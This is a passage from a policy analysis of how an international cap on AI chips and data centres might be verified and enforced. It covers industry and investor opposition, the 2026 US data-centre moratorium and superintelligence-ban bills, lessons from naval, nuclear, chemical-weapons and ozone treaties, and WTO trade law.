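The companies a government has helped to build may also oppose an agreement. Marsh expects leading AI companies to be very powerful by the time anyone tries to verify a deal, and to lobby hard against unplugging their chips, which would cut off their main source of revenue. He recommends using public money, possibly from the CHIPS Act, to develop equipment that would restrict a data centre to running approved models. The companies could then keep selling their services while a limit was in force, though the government would need a few thousand trained installers and auditors.

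A company such as Nvidia depends on customers buying more chips every year. A cap that allowed customers only to replace the chips they have could cut its sales in half, even if existing data centres stayed busy. Chipmakers are therefore likely to keep opposing a limit after the developers who buy from them have stopped.

Some AI executives have said they would accept limits on AI development if the limits applied to everyone. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if a similar condition were met. Elon Musk of xAI had said in December 2025 that he would slow down AI and robotics if he could.

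The executives risked little by making these statements while nobody was offering the condition they named. But the statements suggest that a verified limit could divide the industry, with some developers supporting it and their chip suppliers opposing it.

Investors have more direct reasons to object. AI-related shares fell sharply after the November midterm elections, partly because investors feared restrictions on data centres, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reports that Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and others who favour data centres kept donating to the main Republican campaign groups. The outlet is partisan, and donations do not show how the companies would respond to an international agreement that does not yet exist.

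A chip industry may win votes where the fabs are, but the data centres that use the chips have met public opposition. American Journal News cites an ABC News poll in which 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centres in the United States, and 72 percent opposed building them in their own communities. It also says that hundreds of municipalities have banned such projects.

### The American data-centre moratorium

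Some American politicians want to stop data-centre construction without waiting for other countries. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The bill's official title calls for a moratorium on new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from AI's dangers. The operative passage, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, also covers upgrades. The moratorium would last until such a law expressly ended it.

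Heffernan (2026), who strongly opposes the bill, says in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* that it would apply to sites of more than 20 megawatts with dense server racks or liquid cooling, and to any site that companies use to develop or run AI at scale. To end the moratorium, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give communities a veto over each site and bar government subsidies for data centres, among other conditions.

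The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to countries without similar protections, according to the news report *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. A country could regain access by passing comparable laws, so the ban is closer to a shared control than the November rule on remote access. But the United States would still make the decision, with no inspectors and no promise that other countries would limit their own AI development.

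Chip fabs could stay open under the moratorium, but they would lose much of their market. Nvidia's American customers could not build or upgrade large AI data centres, and many foreign customers could not import the chips. The government could therefore be subsidising chip plants while preventing their most valuable customers from using the chips.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a reasonable pause that would protect humanity, and argues that Congress is far behind in understanding what AI will do. A freeze on data center construction would be easier to check than a limit on training, since construction sites are hard to hide. It would also slow the growth in the number of American chips while governments negotiated.

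But it would not remove the chips already in use. If the United States receives three-quarters of the world's estimated output in 2026, it will have about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. One-fortieth of them, about one million, could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days.

Support for the moratorium grew after the midterms. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats called for one in mid-November. But by American Journal News' count, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. The sponsors will also have to reintroduce it in January because the current Congress is ending.

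Much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity bills, which governments could address without limiting AI. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reports that the House overwhelmingly passed a bill telling state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the power they use. If such rules lowered household bills, many voters might stop objecting, so the polls are not good evidence of support for a treaty.

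Opponents say a freeze would help China. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, argues that how fast a country adds computing power matters more than how much it has, and says China can finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. But he also says that limited access to advanced chips holds China back. Halting American construction would not give Huawei more memory, and the bill would stop American companies from selling China the chips they could no longer use at home. If China relied on Huawei, it would probably need until the early 2030s to match the existing American stock, even on the optimistic forecast for Chinese memory.

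China could catch up in AI capability much sooner, because a company can build a good model with only some of the country's chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The moratorium would let American developers keep training on existing chips, so they would probably stay ahead for longer, but it would also do less to prevent superintelligence than stopping development would.

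### Banning superintelligence instead of data centres

The campaign group ControlAI wants to stop superintelligence but opposes the moratorium. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that developers would spend the money on better algorithms instead, use their existing data centres or build new ones abroad. They cite an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. Part of that fall comes from cheaper computing, so the figures overstate the progress in algorithms. The objection about moving abroad is weaker against Sanders' bill, because its export ban would make it harder to equip a data centre in a country such as the United Arab Emirates.

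Leahy and Alfour also call a domestic ban "unilateral disarmament". Computing power has military, scientific and commercial uses, and they see no reason to expect China to give it up if the United States did. They would accept a national ban on superintelligence itself, because they think a superintelligence would endanger whichever country built it.

A second American bill comes closer to that position. According to Heffernan, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also temporarily stop companies from training or modifying any system at or above 10^25 FLOP, until a new federal department issues safety rules. The bill has not had a hearing or a vote. Unlike the moratorium, it would let companies build data centres and chip plants, but the temporary pause would still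 apply only to American developers.

Leahy and Alfour want international limits on computing power to take effect only after enough countries have joined the agreement. No country would have to stop first, and members could put sanctions or export controls on those that refused to join. They do not specify how many countries or how much computing power would be enough. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China have received 72 and 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, so if members needed 80 percent between them, these two could bring the agreement into force on their own. If other countries built enough of their own chips and data centres to reduce that combined share to 70 percent, some of them would have to sign too.

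## How did earlier agreements treat the industries they limited?

Governments have used an entry condition like this before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined. Enough states had joined by January 1989. Three other agreements also limited what large industries could make or sell: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Their negotiators faced a problem similar to the one chip fabs pose, because shipyards, uranium plants and chemical works can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes.

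### Warships: a cap on fleets but not on shipyards

The naval treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the limits as 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a new capital ship for ten years from November 1921. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended this ban to the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

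Governments could keep as many shipyards as they liked. The yards could even build warships for countries outside the treaty, if each ship stayed within the limits on size and guns and the government told the other members about the contract. The American list of ships to scrap included 13 still under construction, but each country could convert two ships due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers, which saved some of the money already spent.

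The shipyards still lost most of their naval work. Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, a history of Britain's naval arms firms, found that warship orders in hand fell 94 percent, from nearly £12 million before the negotiations to £721,000 six months after the signing. In November 1921, Sheffield steelmakers had warned that they could keep up the quality of armour only through constant practice, according to a press report kept by the National Library of New Zealand.

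The British government paid to preserve some of that skill. In Hansard (1926), the record of Parliament, an MP pointed out that Britain had five armour plants, when one could supply everything the treaty allowed until 1931. The navy minister replied a week later that each manufacturer was getting a share of the orders, at prices that reflected the high cost of small quantities. Hansard (1929) records a yearly payment of £89,997 for keeping up capacity. This was a lawful subsidy to maintain the ability to resume building battleships, much like paying to keep a fab ready in case an AI agreement collapsed.

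It did not save the industry as a whole. A 1933 government survey of 12 companies that had made arms in 1914 found that three had closed and only Vickers could still take large orders of every kind. The main warship builders had formed a secret cartel in 1926 and fixed their prices. When Britain rearmed, its warships cost more and took longer to build than they might have, though Miller mainly blames ministers for acting too late on advice to relieve bottlenecks.

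Navies also moved their spending to other kinds of ship. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Cruisers could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and the large navies soon built to those limits. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the tonnage limit, because other governments could count ships from a distance but not weigh them. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruiser numbers, and the three largest navies did not agree on limits until 1930.

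The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan accepted the lower ratio partly because the treaty also shrank the American fleet. But many Japanese admirals thought 60 percent of the American tonnage was too little to win a war in the Pacific. According to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, they drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts and then demanded equality. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and it walked out of the last conference in January 1936. The treaty expired at the end of that year.

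A cap based on existing stocks would leave China further behind the United States than the naval ratio left Japan. Epoch AI's estimates of past chip sales suggest that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, whereas the naval ratio was 5 to 3. Freezing those shares would spare American industry from cuts, but it would give Chinese leaders even more reason for resentment than the Japanese admirals had.

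### Nuclear power: a right to the dangerous machines

The NPT prohibits nuclear weapons for all its members except the five states that had tested one before 1967. Article IV protects the civilian industry by recognising every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committing members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. States can subsidise reactors and fuel plants as much as they like, but members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they divert no material to weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar bargain for AI, in which members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

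The dispute over Article IV mostly concerns enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and bombs about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and most of the work comes early. Engineers calculate it as

work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed), with V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)),

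where P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.3 percent, a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium takes about 193 units of work. Making the 24 kilograms of 4 percent reactor fuel that could serve as its starting material takes 128 of those units. A state with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore done two-thirds of the work towards a bomb, and at 20 percent enrichment it has done about nine-tenths.

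A uranium enrichment plant that fuels one large reactor performs roughly 100,000 separative work units a year. The same plant could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for about 20 bombs a year, at 25 kilograms per bomb. Similarly, a data centre that runs permitted AI models could be used to develop prohibited ones.

Supplier states restricted sales of nuclear equipment after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The device contained plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the group extended the rules to goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as precision machine tools. It also began requiring most buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, and in 2011 it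 tightened the conditions for selling enrichment technology. Many developing countries have complained that these rules deny them part of what Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised.

The rules slowed the spread of enrichment but did not stop it. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran always said its enrichment was for peaceful purposes. In a 2015 deal, it accepted limits on its centrifuges and uranium stock. It began exceeding them after the United States left the deal, and was enriching uranium to 60 percent when Israel and the United States bombed its plants in June 2025.

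Controls on chip equipment have an advantage over the nuclear suppliers' controls because fewer companies are involved. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. But the nuclear suppliers restricted a technology that most countries did not yet have, whereas China already makes AI chips. An article promising every member the right to peaceful chipmaking would also protect plants that a state could later use to break the agreement.

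### Chemicals: a large industry under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Since almost every country has a chemical industry, the convention sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them.

| Category | Example | Main rule |
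|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, with almost no civilian use | No more than one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used for inks and mustard gas | Declare yearly amounts above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical; inspections above ten times those amounts |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Declare production above 30 tonnes a year; inspections above 200 tonnes |
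| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Declare large plants, which inspectors may visit |

Governments may subsidise any of the permitted production, and the convention requires members to avoid hampering the chemical industry's development. Its 193 members have accepted inspections partly because companies can protect their secrets. Under rules called managed access, a company may cover equipment, put away papers, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. Inspectors can set their instrument to compare a chemical sample only with a library of relevant substances, so they learn whether a banned chemical is present but not what else the sample contains. Routine inspections of Schedule 3 plants last no more than 24 hours.

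American chemical companies helped test these procedures before the convention was finished, then lobbied the US Senate to approve it, partly for commercial reasons. The convention would cut off trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the companies' trade association warned that American exporters could lose up to $600 million a year.

The convention's lists have sometimes been too short. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only after an attack with one in Britain in 2018. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because industry uses so much of it, and Syrian forces used it as a weapon after Syria joined in 2013. Syria had also failed to declare its full chemical programme. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because governments feared the diplomatic damage from a mistaken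 accusation.

A list of AI chips would need regular updates for the same reason. Managed access could work well at a fab, where inspectors mainly need to count wafers. It would be harder to apply to training runs, because inspectors would need to understand the same program the company wants to hide.

### Ozone: production quotas and payments to close plants

Of the earlier agreements, the Montreal Protocol is the closest to a cap on chip production. Its first version required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments introduced a full phase-out, moved its deadline earlier, and covered more chemicals. The contents list in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) also includes hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs but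 are powerful greenhouse gases.

To set a quota, governments multiply the tonnes of each chemical by its power to destroy ozone and add the results, much as researchers convert different chips into H100-equivalents. They calculate consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The 1987 text, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), stopped countries from deducting exports to non-parties from 1993 onward, so those exports used up the allowance for the home market. A country that made 100,000 weighted tonnes and exported 20,000 to parties and 10,000 to non-parties would then record consumption of 80,000 tonnes instead of 70,000.

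Members later banned such exports. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* also bars governments from providing new subsidies, credits or guarantees for exporting plants or equipment that would help non-parties make the controlled chemicals. Subsidies for alternatives are exempt. The subsidy rule is the most direct precedent for a rule on chip subsidies, because it left governments free to support industry at home but stopped them from funding new production in countries outside the protocol. Members can still trade with a non-party if they agree that it complies fully and it supplies the required data. A similar clause might help with Taiwan, which could meet the terms of an AI agreement without joining as a state.

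CFC makers had opposed regulation for years. Several things changed their minds:

- The scientific evidence grew stronger, especially after researchers discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985.
- American producers feared that their own government would restrict them while foreign competitors carried on, so they preferred rules for everyone.
- The largest producer, DuPont, got only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes, which cost more.

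Governments also paid some producers to stop. From 1990 a fund financed by richer countries covered developing countries' extra costs of complying, and in 1999 it promised $150 million to China and $82 million to India for closing their CFC production. The Pause Button proposal suggests using public funds in the same way to end capacity in the chip industry.

Cheating continued on a smaller scale. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one supposedly discontinued CFC were rising. Researchers later used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell.

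AI chips bring in most of Nvidia's revenue, so it is not in DuPont's position. A limit would need to create a replacement product for it to sell. This could be a chip with tamper-resistant monitoring. A rule that phased out unmonitored chips would give manufacturers several years of orders, which might win their support, but buyers would have to pay for the replacements.

### How far does the comparison hold for AI chips?

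| Agreement | What it limited | Support that stayed lawful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | A product: the size and total tonnage of large warships | Any support for shipyards and armour plants | Unlimited numbers of smaller ships; Japan left |
| NPT | A use: nuclear weapons | Reactors and fuel plants under inspection | Civilian enrichment shortens the path to a bomb |
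| Chemical Weapons Convention | A use, with limits on a few products | Permitted chemical production | Gaps in the lists; no surprise inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | Products, through falling production quotas | Substitutes, and payments to close plants | Smuggling and some secret production |

The Washington treaty limited battleships, which only governments bought, so a government that stopped buying them ended the market for them. AI chips have millions of indirect civilian users, and most of their work would remain legal under a training limit. They are therefore more like uranium fuel or phosgene than battleships, and a simple ban on them would be much more expensive than any of these agreements.

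Large civilian volumes also make small diversions hard to notice. Japan designed its nuclear reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 percent accounting error would be 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Nuclear inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and frequent measurements. Chip inspectors would face the same problem with far more items.

Chips have the advantage of aging quickly. The Washington treaty let governments replace capital ships after 20 years, and highly enriched uranium stays usable for far longer than any treaty is likely to last. If a quarter of the remaining AI chips wore out each year and nobody replaced them, 32 percent would be left after four years and 10 percent after eight. But owners often retire chips because better ones are available. If an agreement also stopped chip designs from improving, owners would keep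 old chips longer and the stock would shrink more slowly.

The greatest difference between AI limits and these earlier agreements is that the forbidden act is a computation. The treaty's replacement tables allowed three years to build a battleship, and rivals could watch the construction. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces, and CFCs showed up in air samples hundreds of kilometres from the factory. A chip looks the same after a forbidden run as before it. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about a terabyte, so someone could carry it out of the building on a portable disk. Inspectors would have to catch the run while it was happening or find it in records that its owner would have strong reasons to falsify.

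These differences weaken the case for copying any one of the four agreements. The Montreal Protocol's production quotas and the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access would work fairly well for chip plants. None of the four is a good model for checking data centres.

### Would trade law allow chip subsidies?

A limit would also have to fit the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members include the United States, China and, as a separate customs territory, Taiwan. The WTO's subsidies agreement forbids subsidies that require the recipient to export or to use domestic goods instead of imports. Other subsidies aimed at particular industries are lawful unless they harm another member's industry. That member can then bring a case or charge an extra import duty to offset the subsidy.

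Most grants for fabs fall into the second group. A country that objected to the CHIPS Act would have to show that the subsidised plants had taken sales from its companies or pushed down prices, which is difficult while AI chips are in short supply. Cheap electricity for Chinese data centres that use domestic chips looks easier to challenge, because it rewards buyers for avoiding imports. American government loans for AI exports could also break the rules unless they follow internationally agreed terms for export credit.

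Governments have used these rules against chip subsidies before. In 2003 the United States put a duty of about 44 percent on memory chips from Hynix, now SK Hynix, after deciding that the South Korean government had directed a bailout of the company. The next year it complained to the WTO about Chinese tax refunds for domestically made chips, and China agreed to end them. Neither case concerned the danger of the product. Under trade law, a state could object to a subsidy because it hurt the state's own chipmakers, but not because it shortened another state's breakout time.

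### Would it allow a ban on sales to outsiders?

A cap on chip production would raise few problems under WTO rules, which restrict trade controls, not production limits. A ban on sales to non-parties could raise more, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits most export bans and requires members to treat each other equally. A WTO member outside the AI agreement could therefore complain that others had denied it chips. The countries imposing the ban would have four possible defences.

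The best-known exception is national security. GATT allows a government to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, including action over military supplies or during a war or other international emergency. The United States says each government may decide for itself when this exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, the panel accepted Russia's defence but ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security argument for tariffs on steel and aluminium. A panel might accept that untracked AI chips threatened security, but it could doubt that fear of a future AI system amounted to an emergency.

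A second defence covers measures necessary to protect human life, provided that they don't discriminate unfairly. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles, because the United States had imposed its own method on other countries and negotiated seriously with only some of them. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that allowed comparably effective methods. A chip ban would therefore be easier to defend if the members first tried to negotiate with outsiders and let them regain access by meeting the limit in their own way. American export controls would be hard to defend under this test because American developers face no similar limit.

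The members of an AI agreement could also ask the WTO for a waiver, which normally needs the support of three-quarters of its members. The WTO granted one in 2003 so that governments could refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme meant to keep diamonds from financing wars. Alternatively, they could seek a binding UN Security Council resolution, since GATT does not prevent governments from meeting their duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace. If the United States and China led the agreement, they would still need the council's other three permanent members not to veto the resolution.

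The Montreal Protocol suggests that wide membership may matter more than any of these defences. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes how members trade the controlled chemicals through mandatory import and export licences. No country has brought a WTO case against the protocol's bans on trade with non-members, and since nearly every state has joined, there are few non-members left to object.

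Even a successful complaint might change little. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. In most disputes, the losing country can therefore file an appeal that nobody will decide. China filed a complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States tightened them anyway. A state refused chips under an AI agreement would probably get further by restricting its own exports, as China did with rare earths, than by filing a WTO complaint.
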